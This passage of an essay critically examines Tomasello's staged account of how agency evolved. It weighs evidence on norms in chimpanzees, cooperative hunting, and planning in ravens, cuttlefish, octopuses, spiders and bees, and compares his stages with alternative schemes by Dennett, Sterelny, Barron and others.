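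Newer evidence also weakens the contrast between children and the three young chimpanzees that ignored an adult who stopped playing. *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* reports that both chimpanzees and bonobos try to get a passive partner to rejoin a game. Tomasello had already commented on similar reports about bonobos playing with people. He notes that when two bonobos had a toy, each preferred to play with it alone and neither tried to bring the other back. He argues that apes, unlike children, need an unusually skilled and willing partner.

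### Theft and infanticide

Someone who believes stealing is wrong should object even when the thief robs somebody else. Katrin Riedl, Keith Jensen, Call and Tomasello tested chimpanzees for this in *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees* (2012). A chimpanzee could collapse a tray so that a thief lost the food it had just stolen. Dominant chimpanzees did this when the food had been their own, but not when it had belonged to another chimpanzee, even a relative. In *Restorative Justice in Children* (2015), the same researchers found that three-year-olds were as likely to intervene for someone else as for themselves. The children had less to fear, though, because their thief was a puppet.

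A chimpanzee might also disapprove of theft and still see no reason to risk a fight over it. Humans, too, start punishing others fairly late when doing so means a loss to themselves. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites experiments in which children accepted such a loss from the age of six, about three years after they start protesting at a puppet's mistakes. The chimpanzees' failure to punish is therefore weaker evidence against norms than a failure to protest would be if they had an easy, safe way to do it.

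Researchers have also reported chimpanzees and pigtailed macaques breaking up other animals' fights without taking sides. They might do this because they think fighting is wrong, or because a quiet group suits them. *Third-party punishment-like behavior in a rat model* describes rats that approached mice they had seen attacking other mice, but only if the rats had grown up under particular conditions. The researchers doubt that this was mere curiosity, because the rats showed no more interest in the attackers than in the victims afterwards. However, approaching an attacker falls well short of showing that the rats believed it had done wrong.

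Bystanders' reactions may reveal disapproval even when they don't act on it. In *Chimpanzees' Bystander Reactions to Infanticide*, Rudolf von Rohr, van Schaik and colleagues (2015) showed chimpanzees videos of unfamiliar chimpanzees attacking an infant. Other videos showed chimpanzees cracking nuts or hunting a monkey, or adults displaying and fighting. The viewers looked at the infanticide about four times as long as at the other scenes, according to The New Daily (2015). The researchers ruled out screams as the explanation because other videos also contained them.

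Surprise is harder to rule out. Psychologists use long looks to find out what human babies don't expect, and attacks on infants may be rarer than fights between males. A chimpanzee can expect adults to leave infants alone without thinking that they ought to. Signs of distress would have helped distinguish these explanations, but The Quint reports only limited evidence that the videos aroused the viewers. Claudia Rudolf von Rohr suggests that chimpanzees detect violations among strangers but respond emotionally only to those in their own group. That is possible, but the experiment showed only strangers, so it can't support her suggestion.

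### What makes a pattern a norm?

For Tomasello, a norm is a standard that members of a group share, apply to themselves as well as to others, and regard as legitimate. Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews give a less demanding account in *A new framework for the psychology of norms* (2022). They start from patterns of behaviour that a community's members socially maintain, whether by punishing those who deviate or by encouraging or befriending those who conform. Members need no idea of a "we" to do this. In *Human and nonhuman norms*, Andrews, Westra and a co-author grade responses to violations instead of looking for a single threshold. They place punishment by the victim at a lower level than punishment by a bystander, and acknowledge that researchers haven't been able to produce bystander punishment in chimpanzees in the laboratory.

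The table shows how the two definitions would classify the same behaviour.

| Behaviour | Is it a norm if social maintenance is enough? | Is it a norm if it takes a shared standard? |
|---|---|---|
| A chimpanzee punishes the thief that robbed it | Yes, if such punishment keeps theft rare in the group | No, because the victim may only be defending its own food |
| A bystander breaks up a fight | Yes, if this keeps fights rare | Not without evidence that the bystander thinks nobody should fight |
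| A female chimpanzee joins a new group and adopts its less efficient way of cracking nuts | Only if the others encourage it or discourage her old way | No, because she may just like to do what others do |
| Chimpanzees stare at an infanticide | No, because staring doesn't maintain anything | No, because they may only be surprised |
| A three-year-old corrects a puppet's move in a game | Yes, if such corrections keep players to the rules | Yes, if she thinks the rule binds everyone who plays |

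Researchers can apply the wider definition without guessing what an animal thinks. It also covers a lot of human behaviour that is hard to classify under Tomasello's definition, since many people follow a dress code out of habit or fear of embarrassment without ever asking whether it is legitimate. But we can't use it to determine whether chimpanzees feel bound by anything. Tomasello could accept that chimpanzees have norms in the wider sense and still claim that obligation is uniquely human. He would then have to stop treating norms in general as a human invention, which seems to me a reasonable concession. The infanticide result doesn't establish a norm under either definition.

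### Wolves, dolphins and the stag hunt

In *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency*, Downes, Forber and Shepherd (2025) approach the question through hunting, which Tomasello thinks made early humans into joint agents. Wolves in Yellowstone National Park hunt elk more successfully as their group grows to four. In larger groups, some wolves hang back and let others do the work, and success tends to fall slightly. Bison are more dangerous, and wolves hunting them do better with every extra member up to about eleven. In groups of four or fewer, wolves are only about half as likely to start chasing bison as elk, so they evidently take account of how many companions they have.

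Some dolphins coordinate even more closely. Off Hawaii, groups of 16 to 28 spinner dolphins herd fish into a dense patch, form a circle around it, and dart in to feed in pairs, taking turns. In the Florida Keys, one bottlenose dolphin drives fish towards a line of others that wait to catch them. The driver's whistles before the hunt differ from its whistles at other times.

Downes and colleagues use these cases to argue against inferring a uniquely human capacity for joint agency from sophisticated cooperation. They argue that cooperation varies by degrees across species and depends on many abilities, such as tracking companions and communicating with them, each with its own evolutionary history. They also point out that solving the problem of cooperative hunting doesn't take much thought. Theorists often represent this problem as a stag hunt, the game on which the experiment with raisins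 and bananas was based.

Suppose a stag is worth 4 to each of two hunters who chase it together and nothing to one who chases it alone, while a hare is worth 2 to anyone. A stag hunter whose partner also hunts stags with probability q gets 4q on average. That beats chasing hares only if q is more than one half, so a few stag hunters scattered among hare hunters will do badly. But if stag hunters live near one another and find a willing partner 60 per cent of the time, they get 2.4 on average. Natural selection will then spread stag hunting even among animals that can't form a plan.

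Tomasello can accept all this. He already grants that chimpanzees adjust to one another when they hunt monkeys, and his claim is about what partners owe each other. If anything, the wolves' behavior supports his claim, because they help when their help makes a difference and don't when it doesn't. The dolphins are a harder case, since we would expect animals with a rule about turns to take turns. But the researchers saw no dolphin cheat, so nobody knows whether the others would have objected.

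The paper's other criticism is that joint agency, if it was a late combination of abilities, can't explain how those abilities first evolved. Tomasello can answer that early humans first hunted together as chimpanzees do, with one setting off and others following. Once they depended on such hunts for food, those who made reliable partners would have done better, and joint agency could have developed from there. This answer is coherent, but it means that joint agency had to result from cooperative hunting before it could cause anything else.

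### A horse and its rider

Papadopoulos argues that collaboration requires none of the four signs that Tomasello and his colleagues use to set human collaboration apart: learning a partner's role by playing one's own, communicating throughout a task, insisting on finishing it, and sharing the rewards. If a father and his small child set out to meet someone at a station, the child takes part just by following him, without understanding the whole plan, and a dog that follows them does much the same.

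He then offers another account of collaboration, based on the *Zhuangzi*, an early Taoist text. In one story, a keeper tells his monkeys that they will get three chestnuts in the morning and four in the evening. They are furious, so he offers four in the morning and three in the evening, and they are content. The keeper succeeds by giving up his own plan rather than forming a joint one. Papadopoulos also discusses a horse and rider, who continually adjust to each other through touch, although they could never swap roles. On this view, everyone is always acting alongside others, and some do it more skilfully. A child who demands that her partner resume a game might even be the less skilful collaborator, because she isn't adapting to him.

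He also objects to the stages themselves, because they imply that individuals become social only once they are clever enough. Garter snakes seek company and associate with particular individuals, although Tomasello would place a reptile at his first stage. This objection doesn't contradict Tomasello's view, since he denies that simpler agents share goals, not that they are social.

Tomasello also has a good answer about the four signs. He doesn't need each sign to be necessary, because together they can still count as evidence, just as a doctor can diagnose measles from its symptoms although no single one is essential. The horse and rider don't undermine his main claim either. They coordinate beautifully, but the horse gives no sign of thinking that the rider owes it anything. This notion of collaboration is broad enough to include adapting to the seasons, so we can't use it to tell which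 animals feel obliged.

Papadopoulos is more persuasive when he argues that the signs reflect how educated Western parents raise their children. Researchers usually test for joint attention, in which two individuals knowingly attend to the same thing, by watching how a child plays with objects and responds to explicit communication. In 2022, Kim Bard and colleagues compared chimpanzees with human infants from several societies, including Nso and Aka communities in Central Africa, where families socialise children differently. According to Papadopoulos, chimpanzees performed much as humans did once the measures allowed for touch and other kinds of interaction. Tests of commitment could have the same bias, because a child who has learned to fit in with others may be less likely to protest when a partner stops.

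## Do crows, octopuses and bees break the sequence?

Crows and parrots do as well as apes on some of the tests behind Tomasello's account. Ravens matched chimpanzees on the transparent cylinder test, and a grey parrot reasoned by exclusion more reliably than chimpanzees did. Researchers have also reported self-control in cuttlefish, planned detours in spiders and inventive problem-solving in bees. None of these birds or invertebrates is on the line of descent from early vertebrates to humans.

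### A ladder or a tree?

In *Scala Naturae* (1969), the psychologists William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell made the classic objection to sequences like Tomasello's. The scala naturae, or ladder of nature, is an ancient ranking of living things from lowest to highest. Hodos and Campbell accused comparative psychologists of keeping the ladder long after biologists had replaced it with a tree. If goldfish, pigeons, rats and monkeys score progressively higher on a test, that order doesn't show how the tested ability evolved. Rats don't descend from pigeons, and all four animals belong to separate lineages that have been evolving for equally long. Hodos and Campbell accepted inferences about the past only from species chosen to represent a single lineage.

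In *Up the Staircase of Agency* (2024), a generally friendly review of the book, the Russian anthropologist Alexander Kozintsev calls Tomasello's scheme a modern scala naturae that leads to humans instead of God. He then partly defends it, arguing that if branches leave a common trunk one after another and some members of each survive, the survivors mark points along the trunk. He adds that without humans the ladder would end at chimpanzees.

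This defence proves less than it seems to, because every living species has its own line of ancestors that could be treated as the main one. A psychologist interested in ravens could start from the same early vertebrates and trace the line through the dinosaurs, which would put humans on a side branch. Tomasello treats the human line as the main one only because he wants to explain humans. That is harmless if he claims only to give the history of one lineage, and in an abstract for a talk he does limit his typology to "creatures that were ancestral to humans".

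But his conclusions extend beyond the human line to animals in general. Spinuzzi quotes him as writing that "only a few basic types of psychological Bauplans exist" for agency, despite the great variety of species. (A Bauplan is a basic body plan.) Evidence from octopuses could contradict this general claim, though not a history of the human line.

The ladder objection therefore includes three complaints that need different answers. Other lineages may have reached the same abilities, they may have acquired them in a different order, and living lizards and squirrels may be poor evidence about long-extinct animals.

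### Choosing a tool for later

*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath, 2017) describes an experiment in which five ravens learned to open a box of food with a particular tool. The ravens later saw the box without the tool, and the experimenters then took the box away. An hour later, each raven could choose one object from a selection that included the tool. The box came back 15 minutes after that, and the ravens opened it 86 per cent of the time. They did nearly as well, at 78 per cent, with a token that they could later exchange for food. They also succeeded after a delay of 17 hours, and often passed up a small piece of food to take the tool. Ravens don't normally use tools or barter in the wild, so an inherited habit such as hiding food can't easily explain the result.

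Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf objected in *Flexible Planning in Ravens?* (2017) that the birds might have learned to value the tool and the token because both had led to good food during training, whereas the other objects had not. A raven might then take the tool without thinking about the box. Osvath and Kabadayi rejected this criticism in a published reply, but Johan Lind showed in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018) that a simulated learner with no ability to plan could reproduce the ravens' choices. His model also accounted for great apes' choices in similar experiments, so the objection applies equally to the apes.

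A better design offers two tools that have both been useful before. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), Markus Boeckle and colleagues showed crows a baited apparatus, let them choose from five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The crows took the tool that fitted the apparatus they had just seen and ignored tools that had worked on others, which a preference for one tool can't explain. But a crow could still have remembered which apparatus it had seen and picked the matching tool without imagining itself using it, so the experiment is stronger evidence of flexible preparation than of imagination.

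Osvath told The Christian Science Monitor that monkeys "don't even pass the baseline studies" for this kind of planning (*Ravens offer new clues about how animal intelligence evolved*, 2017). If he is right, ravens have a planning ability that monkeys lack, and Tomasello's concession that crows evolved executive control doesn't go far enough.

In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (2016), Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner found another ability in ravens that Tomasello associates with apes. Ravens first learned to look through a peephole into the next room. Later, the experimenters played raven sounds from that room while the birds were hiding food. When the peephole was open, the birds guarded their food as they did when another raven could see them, but they didn't when it was closed. No bird was in the other room, so they could not have been reacting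 to where a rival was looking. They may have learned that an open peephole is risky, but they had only looked through it themselves, so they would still have had to apply that experience to a competitor. This evidence is at least as good as the evidence that a subordinate chimpanzee knows what a dominant one can see.

### Waiting for a shrimp

In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021), Alexandra Schnell and colleagues gave six cuttlefish a version of the test of whether an animal will give up a small reward for a better one. A cuttlefish could eat a piece of raw prawn at once or wait for a live shrimp, which it preferred, but taking the prawn meant losing the shrimp. Each cuttlefish's longest wait was between 50 and 130 seconds, which is comparable to the waits of some large-brained vertebrates.

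Cuttlefish hide from predators by staying still and camouflaged, and Schnell's group suggests that their self-control could be a by-product of this way of life. But when a symbol showed that the shrimp would remain out of reach, the cuttlefish took the prawn instead of waiting. They had learned when waiting would get them the shrimp, and could hold back from food that was available to them. Those that waited longest also learned a reversal task faster, although a correlation among six animals is fragile.

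Octopuses are harder to classify. *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* calls the octopus the "veritable poster child" for complex brains among invertebrates. Julian Finn, Tom Tregenza and Mark Norman reported in *Defensive tool use in a coconut-carrying octopus* (2009) that veined octopuses in Indonesia carry coconut shells beneath their bodies and later shelter in them. The shells are awkward to carry and give little protection on the way, so carrying them looks like preparation for the future. It could also be an inherited habit, as some researchers think nut-burying is in squirrels, and researchers can't tell which from observations in the wild.

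The octopus's nervous system is a bigger challenge to Tomasello's short list of plans. About two thirds of its neurons are in its arms, which can carry out many movements with little help from the brain. *Multi-trait convergent trends*, a reply to critics, describes an argument by Agrillo and co-authors that decentralised nervous systems can support complex cognition. If octopuses make flexible choices through interactions among semi-independent parts, without an executive tier above them, they have a form of agency missing from his typology.

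The evidence doesn't establish that crows, octopuses and bees break the sequence. Tamar Gutnick and colleagues (2011), in *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm*, found that octopuses could learn to reach through a maze with a single arm towards a compartment they could see. What an octopus sees can therefore guide what one arm does. Some central control must exist, but the experiment doesn't show how the rest of the work is divided between brain and arms.

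### A spider's route and a bee's shortcut

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spider that hunts other spiders, often by taking detours. In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (2016), Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 species, made up of *Portia* and its relatives. From the top of a tower, a spider could see two boxes, one containing prey. To reach either box, it had to climb down and take a walkway, and it could no longer see the prey once it left the tower. Sometimes it had to pass the start of the wrong walkway first. All 15 species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one.

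The spiders must have retained some information about the route as they climbed down the tower, but they need not have compared the two routes in imagination. In *Scanning and route selection in the jumping spider Portia labiata* (1999), Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew studied where spiders looked before setting off and explained the spiders' choices by simple rules. Roughly, a spider's gaze follows an unbroken path away from the prey, turns back at a gap, and settles on something the spider can walk towards. A spider following these rules would usually choose the complete route without representing it as the better of two. Tomasello's squirrel also looks along two routes before it moves, so if a scanning rule is enough to explain the spider's choice, he needs evidence that it isn't enough to explain the squirrel's.

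Bumblebees have done well on tasks they would never encounter in the wild. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (2017), Olli Loukola and colleagues trained bees to move a ball to the centre of a platform for sugar water. Untrained bees then watched a demonstrator move the farthest of three balls, because the researchers had fixed the nearer ones in place. When the observers were tested with all the balls free to move, they generally used the nearest one, even if its colour was new to them. They learned better from watching another bee, or a model of one, than from watching a magnet move the ball.

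The observer bees had evidently learned more than a sequence of movements. They already knew that the ball belonged in the centre, and an animal with that goal would benefit from starting with the closest ball. But a bee could also try whichever ball it met first near the centre and find that it worked. The choice of ball therefore doesn't prove that the bees compared the distances.

Alice Bridges and colleagues used a harder task in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024). A bee had to push aside one tab on a box, for no reward, before it could push a second tab and reach sugar water. Bees left with the box for up to 24 days never solved it, and the researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step. Five of 15 observers then learned both steps from a demonstrator without that extra reward. This is a modest success rate,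 and watching may have helped mainly by drawing the observers to the right tab. Still, the result makes it hard to place bees at a level where agents make only a few tightly constrained decisions. It doesn't bear on whether bees are socially normative agents in Tomasello's sense, because learning from another bee involves no sense that the lesson is binding.

### What has evolved twice?

In *The Mentality of Crows*, Emery and Clayton argue that crows and apes share a cognitive tool kit of causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and prospection (thinking ahead), which evolved separately in very different brains. These abilities span more than one of Tomasello's stages, since he would put imagining an action in the second and reasoning about hidden causes in the third. Seed (2009) asks what exactly has evolved convergently, since two animals may solve the same problem with different processes.

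Tomasello's account can be true even if other lineages evolved the same abilities separately. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes independently, and that doesn't make accounts of how the human eye evolved false. Convergence could even support his account. The human lineage evolved only once, so we can't tell from it alone whether the order of events was necessary or accidental. If crows also acquired flexible pursuit of goals first, then executive control, then reflection, the order would look less like an accident of human ancestry. To find out, researchers would have to compare crows with pigeons, chickens and ostriches, much as Tomasello compares apes with squirrels.

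Convergence would be a bigger problem for Tomasello's account if the shared abilities did not evolve entirely independently. Osvath and his co-authors ask whether complex cognition arises repeatedly only because lineages face similar pressures, or whether it also depends on structures that evolved earlier. If crows and apes both built on structures inherited from their last common ancestor, which lived over 300 million years ago, then early land vertebrates already had some of what Tomasello attributes to mammals.

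Shared weaknesses can help distinguish inheritance from convergence, because natural selection is less likely to produce the same odd limitations twice than the same useful ability. In a commentary in Tomasello's *Why We Cooperate* (2009), the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke defends comparing species as a way to separate ancient abilities from uniquely human ones, though she recalls that earlier researchers were criticized for ranking animals from lower to higher. Human infants can keep track of no more than three hidden objects at a time. Monkeys have the same limits, which she treats as the signature of a shared system, and researchers have found some of that system's properties in birds. Comparable work on choice and self-monitoring would be a better guide than another list of tasks that crows can pass.

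### Could the order be different?

An animal with a later capacity but not an earlier one would be stronger evidence against the sequence than any number of clever crows. But no animal could have the reflective tier without the executive tier, because Tomasello defines the reflective tier as the one that monitors the executive tier. That part of the order is true by definition, so evidence from animals can't confirm or refute it.

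Inferring hidden causes is different, because an animal might conceivably do this without being able to weigh two options. None of the animals described here is a clear example. Ravens are good at restraint as well as planning. Honey bees avoid difficult choices, which resembles a sign of metacognition, but nobody has shown that they lack executive control, so they don't reverse the order either.

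Species' scores on a single task don't always follow Tomasello's order. Lucie Salwiczek and colleagues (2012), in *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans*, offered animals two portions of food, one of which would disappear unless they ate it first. Adult cleaner wrasse soon learned to eat that one first, while most of the primates still performed at chance after 100 trials. Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off other fish, and they serve visiting fish before residents because visitors won't wait. The researchers think the adults had learned the rule from experience on the reef, since young wrasse did not learn it as adults did. A fish can therefore beat an ape at a choice that suits its way of life without having a higher tier of control, so we can't use a single task to place a species in the order.

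Evidence that an early mammal already had an "ape" capacity would weaken Tomasello's account more than evidence from crows, octopuses or bees, because it would change the order of stages in the human lineage itself. *Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006), by Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues, reports a test for such a capacity. Rats learned that a light came before a tone and also before food. When they later heard the tone alone, they went to look for food, as if the light must have come on. When they caused the tone by pressing a lever, they looked less often, as if they knew they had caused it themselves. Their behaviour resembles that of the chimpanzees that stopped trusting a rattle after a stone came out of the box.

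Dominic Dwyer, John Starns and Robert Honey argued in *"Causal reasoning" in rats* (2009) that pressing the lever may simply have kept the rats from checking the food tray. This is a serious possibility, although in the original experiment pressing a lever did not reduce visits when it produced a sound that had been paired directly with food. The dispute matters more to Tomasello's sequence than the abilities of ravens do. If the causal reading holds up, and primates inherited the ability from the ancestor they share with rodents, he would have to move this part of his third stage back by tens of millions of years.

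### Squirrels and lizards as ancestors

The objection to using living species as stand-ins for extinct ancestors is the only one Tomasello can't answer by limiting his account to the human line, because he needs the stand-ins to reconstruct that line. Living lizards, for example, may have lost abilities that the first land vertebrates had.

Suppose that mammals and birds can both hold back from a tempting mistake and that lizards can't. The ability may have evolved separately in mammals and birds, or it may have evolved once in their common ancestor and later been lost in lizards. Each history requires two changes, so counting changes doesn't favour either. Now suppose that fish have the ability too, as the guppies' cylinder scores suggest. Separate origins would then require three changes, but one early origin and a loss in lizards would still require only two. This count is crude because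 it treats gains and losses as equally likely and each group as uniform. Even so, a few more good results from fish would make lizards look like a poor model for the first stage.

Studies of platypuses, echidnas and opossums would help test conclusions about early mammals drawn from squirrels and rats, because their branches split from the human line much earlier than the rodent branch did. If these animals also compared options before acting, it would be far more plausible that the first mammals had an executive tier.

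Chimpanzees are better stand-ins, because their line and ours separated only about six million years ago. Kozintsev points out that the primatologist Richard Wrangham put the common ancestor in the same genus as living chimpanzees. But the discoverers of *Ardipithecus*, an early relative of humans that lived 4.4 million years ago, concluded from its skeleton that the ancestor was unlike a chimpanzee in important ways. Tomasello also draws on bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, however, and the traits all great apes share don't depend on the peculiarities of one species.

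Kozintsev's main criticism is that enormous stretches of time separate the stages. He asks about fish, amphibians, lemurs and monkeys, and Tomasello admits he has no answers for them. Without these animals, gradual change would look like a series of separate steps to anyone who sampled it at only four points. Nearly 200 million years separate the first mammals from the first great apes, and lemurs and monkeys could fill in part of that gap.

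Kozintsev accepts that minds became more complex but thinks only the last break, the arrival of language, is beyond doubt. Tomasello told Carroll that language is "the icing on the cake" and depends on older ways of sharing attention, such as pointing. Spelke suggests the reverse, that language may be what lets children combine their understanding of people as agents with their understanding of people as partners. The problem of stand-ins is smallest at this step, because researchers can study humans directly and compare them with several living great apes.

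## Are stages or separate capacities the better description?

Kozintsev suspected that Tomasello's four kinds of agent look separate only because Tomasello samples a gradual change at four points. Data on more species would help test this, but researchers also need to know what pattern in those data would indicate a real stage.

### What a stage rules out

Suppose researchers score each species on four capacities: pursuing a goal flexibly, holding back a tempting response, comparing options before acting, and monitoring its own decisions. If the capacities can vary independently, there are 16 possible combinations. Tomasello's account allows only four: none of the capacities, flexible pursuit alone (lizards), everything except monitoring (squirrels), or all four capacities (apes).

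Tomasello's staged account rules out some combinations of capacities that a list of separate capacities would allow. He puts restraint and comparison in the same executive tier, so an animal should not have one without the other. He also makes each tier depend on the one below, so no animal should monitor choices that it can't make.

A new stage should also change several kinds of behaviour together. If squirrels have an executive tier, they should differ from lizards in how they find food, hide it and avoid predators. It is less clear whether a new stage should change the older abilities too. *Tension in the Natural History of Human Thinking*, Moll's commentary on one of Tomasello's earlier books, argues that he wavers between an additive and a transformative account of what is special about humans. A new ability leaves the old ones unchanged on an additive account but changes them on a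 transformative one. *Biological Agency: Its Subjective Foundations and a Large-Scale Taxonomy* rejects the additive picture of metacognition, in which an upper layer uses a base layer without changing it.

This difference could be tested. If the tiers are additive, a rat too distracted to plan should behave roughly like a goal-directed agent, such as a lizard. If they are transformative, it should behave like a rat having trouble and not closely resemble a lizard.

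### Other ways of drawing the steps

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996), the philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted creatures into four kinds by how they try out new behaviour. Godfrey-Smith (2025) describes these kinds in *Towers and Trees*. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures can run the trial internally and discard a bad option without performing it. Gregorian creatures use social tools, especially language.

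Dennett's Popperian creature closely resembles Tomasello's intentional agent, but his tower has no separate step for apes. Dennett (2019) later conceded that he had "skimped" on how Skinnerian creatures could evolve into Popperian ones, and Popperian into Gregorian. Without such an account, his tower is useful for classifying creatures but explains little about how they evolved.

In *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, Sterelny (2001) notes that nearly all organisms detect something. Some bacteria can detect the direction of oxygen-free water. Representing the world takes more than detection. Sterelny distinguishes how robustly an animal tracks something from how many responses it can make to it. A bird that recognises hawks by their outline, their call and other birds' alarm tracks them robustly, but if it only dives for cover, its range of responses is narrow.

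Sterelny also denies that beliefs and preferences must evolve together. An animal could have a detailed picture of its surroundings but only a simple hierarchy of drives, in which thirst, for example, always overrides hunger. This is awkward for a stage theory because it separates what seems to be the most basic pair of capacities, knowing how things are and wanting them to be different. Tomasello could answer that a drive is enough to supply the goal value in a feedback loop, but his first stage would then include both animals with preferences and animals without them.

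According to Metapsychology's review of *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, Sterelny thinks different mechanisms can underlie the same representations. A raven and a chimpanzee could therefore have reached the same step with very different brains. He doesn't claim his taxonomy is privileged, and accepts that one could classify minds on entirely different principles.

In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) object to using capacities as steps. They argue that if a new capacity was useful straight away, ordinary natural selection explains it, and calling it a major transition adds nothing to that explanation. If it benefited only distant descendants, its usefulness can't explain why it evolved.

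They look instead for changes in how information flows through the nervous system, and find five types of organisation. A hydra has a decentralised net of nerves and no brain. In flatworms and nematodes, information flows mainly one way, from the senses through a central brain to the muscles. Insect brains are recurrent, meaning later stages of processing feed back into earlier ones. Vertebrates and cephalopods have what the paper calls laminated brains, in which many such loops run side by side and interact. Humans can also represent this flow of information and change it to suit a task.

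Barron and colleagues propose that efficiency drove these changes. Suppose a calculation takes ten steps and each step needs 1,000 neurons. A one-way network needs 10,000 neurons, while a recurrent one can use the same 1,000 ten times, which takes longer but saves energy. The animal may at first do nothing new with its more efficient brain, but its descendants can evolve abilities that were previously out of reach, such as remembering a stimulus long enough to link it to a later one. On this view, the parts of a stage need not appear together, because the brain's architecture can change long before the abilities it makes possible evolve.

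This proposal gives Tomasello a better reason than the number of neurons for excluding the worm *C. elegans*, because information in the worm's nervous system flows mostly one way. The worm's movements still change what it senses, which creates a feedback loop through its surroundings. But the proposal puts lizards, rats and apes in the same category, so it can't explain how a chimpanzee differs from a lizard. It also attributes to insects a simple ability to predict the results of their actions, an ability Tomasello assigns to the executive tier. Barron and colleagues describe their explanations as speculative because brains don't fossilise.

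| Scheme | What counts as a step | Insects | Rats | Great apes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasello | A new tier of control, or control shared with others | Not placed, because they are off the human line | Intentional | Rational |
| Dennett | A new way of trying out behaviour | At least Skinnerian if they learn by trial and error | Popperian if they test options internally | Popperian if they test options internally |
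| Sterelny | Representing the world as well as detecting it; having preferences as well as drives | Depends on what they represent and what moves them | Depends on what they represent and what moves them | Between reading behaviour and reading minds |
| Barron and colleagues | A change in how information flows through the nervous system | Recurrent | Laminated | Laminated, like other vertebrates |

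The entries that begin with "depends" or contain an "if" apply Dennett's and Sterelny's definitions and are not their own verdicts.

If agency came in stages, we would expect researchers with different starting points to find the same ones. There is some agreement on the step at which animals begin to test actions internally. Dennett and Tomasello both include it, as do Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, whose five transitions in learning Barron and colleagues summarise. But people may pick out this ability because it matters so much to us. The accounts differ a good deal on the other boundaries, and *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* describes the transitions between its own upper three levels as fluid.

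### Profiles instead of rungs

The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton describe agency using seven capacities rather than a single scale in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), a working paper updated in 2026. An agent can represent its surroundings, itself and its options; have goals; work out how good each option is likely to be; choose on that basis; plan and monitor itself; learn when results differ from what it expected; and do all this without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees, so an agent is a point in a seven-dimensional space. A sponge larva is low on most of them. It can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds somewhere on a reef to settle.

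The profile view allows for kinds of agent, because Chai and Railton suggest that clusters of points might correspond to different types. Tomasello's stages would then be clusters of species, with few or no species between them. Those who hold the profile view just don't assume in advance that these clusters exist.

Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, aims instead to explain free will as a form of control. His six capacities are detaching one's thinking from the immediate situation, acting from one's own needs, generating alternatives, governing oneself by norms, keeping to intentions over time, and recognising which actions and outcomes are one's own. He says that each can be described independently and comes in degrees, but proposes that responsible autonomy requires all six. On this proposal, an animal that was good at the other five but could not govern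 itself by norms would not be a responsible agent.

The two lists overlap, but only Chai and Railton treat learning as a separate capacity, and only Verschure includes norms among the core capacities. Choosing the dimensions of a profile can therefore be as arbitrary as choosing stages.

A profile keeps information that a ranking loses. The scores below, which run from 0 to 3, are rough guesses for illustration only, and the honeybee's score for restraint is based on almost no evidence.

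| Dimension (illustrative scores) | Lizard | Honeybee | Raven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding another way to reach a goal | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Finding its way around | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Holding back a tempting response | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Telling others where food is | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 9 | 10 |

The same scores can produce different rankings, depending on how we combine them. If we add them up, the raven comes first. If communication counts double, the honeybee leads by 12 to 11. If we rank each animal by its lowest score, as we might if every capacity were essential, the honeybee and the raven tie at 1.

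The raven scores at least as high as the lizard on every row, so it ranks higher whatever weights we give the rows. But the raven and the honeybee each score higher than the other on some row, so ranking them requires deciding which rows matter more. Even a total of 9 is not very informative, since an animal that never communicated but scored 3 on everything else would get the same total.

### Why some profiles may be impossible

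The best defence of stages is that these dimensions can't vary independently. In their own list, Chai and Railton define expectation as a combination of representation and goals, so an agent with no goals can't be high on expectation. They also describe their seven capacities as a connected "functional kind", meaning that they work together to accomplish a task.

The same reasoning applies to the 16 combinations. Suppose comparing options requires a goal to compare them by and enough restraint to hold back the rejected option. Suppose also that monitoring a decision requires having compared options. Then only six combinations are possible: none of the capacities, flexible pursuit alone, restraint alone, pursuit with restraint, pursuit with restraint and comparison, and all four.

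Six is much closer to Tomasello's four than to 16. The important difference is the animal that pursues goals and can restrain itself but never compares options. Dependence between capacities doesn't rule out such an animal, and guppies might be an example. Restraint is useful on its own, for instance to an animal hiding from a predator, so there is no obvious reason it would have evolved only after comparison. Tomasello therefore has a better case for the order in which the capacities evolved than for the claim that they evolved in groups.

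Tomasello might look to children for more support. In *Agency and Cognitive Development*, he argues that children's capacities change because they belong to a single maturing architecture. He says learning can't be the whole explanation, because children could then learn anything at any age. That is a good argument for maturation, but separate capacities could also mature, each on its own timetable.

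### Monitoring without restraint?

Researchers could test the order of the stages by looking for animals that monitor their own decisions but are poor at holding back a response. They would have to give both kinds of task to the same individuals.

A monitoring task tests Tomasello's claim only if it measures the kind of monitoring he means. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* notes that researchers often call executive processes metacognitive because they monitor and control other processes, but only some metacognition involves representing one's own mental states. If an impulsive honeybee avoided hard choices, Tomasello could say that it merely felt uncertain. The experiment in which a box rattled and chimpanzees then saw a stone or a leaf come out of it is closer to what he means by reflection, although the chimpanzees may have been reasoning only about what made the noise.

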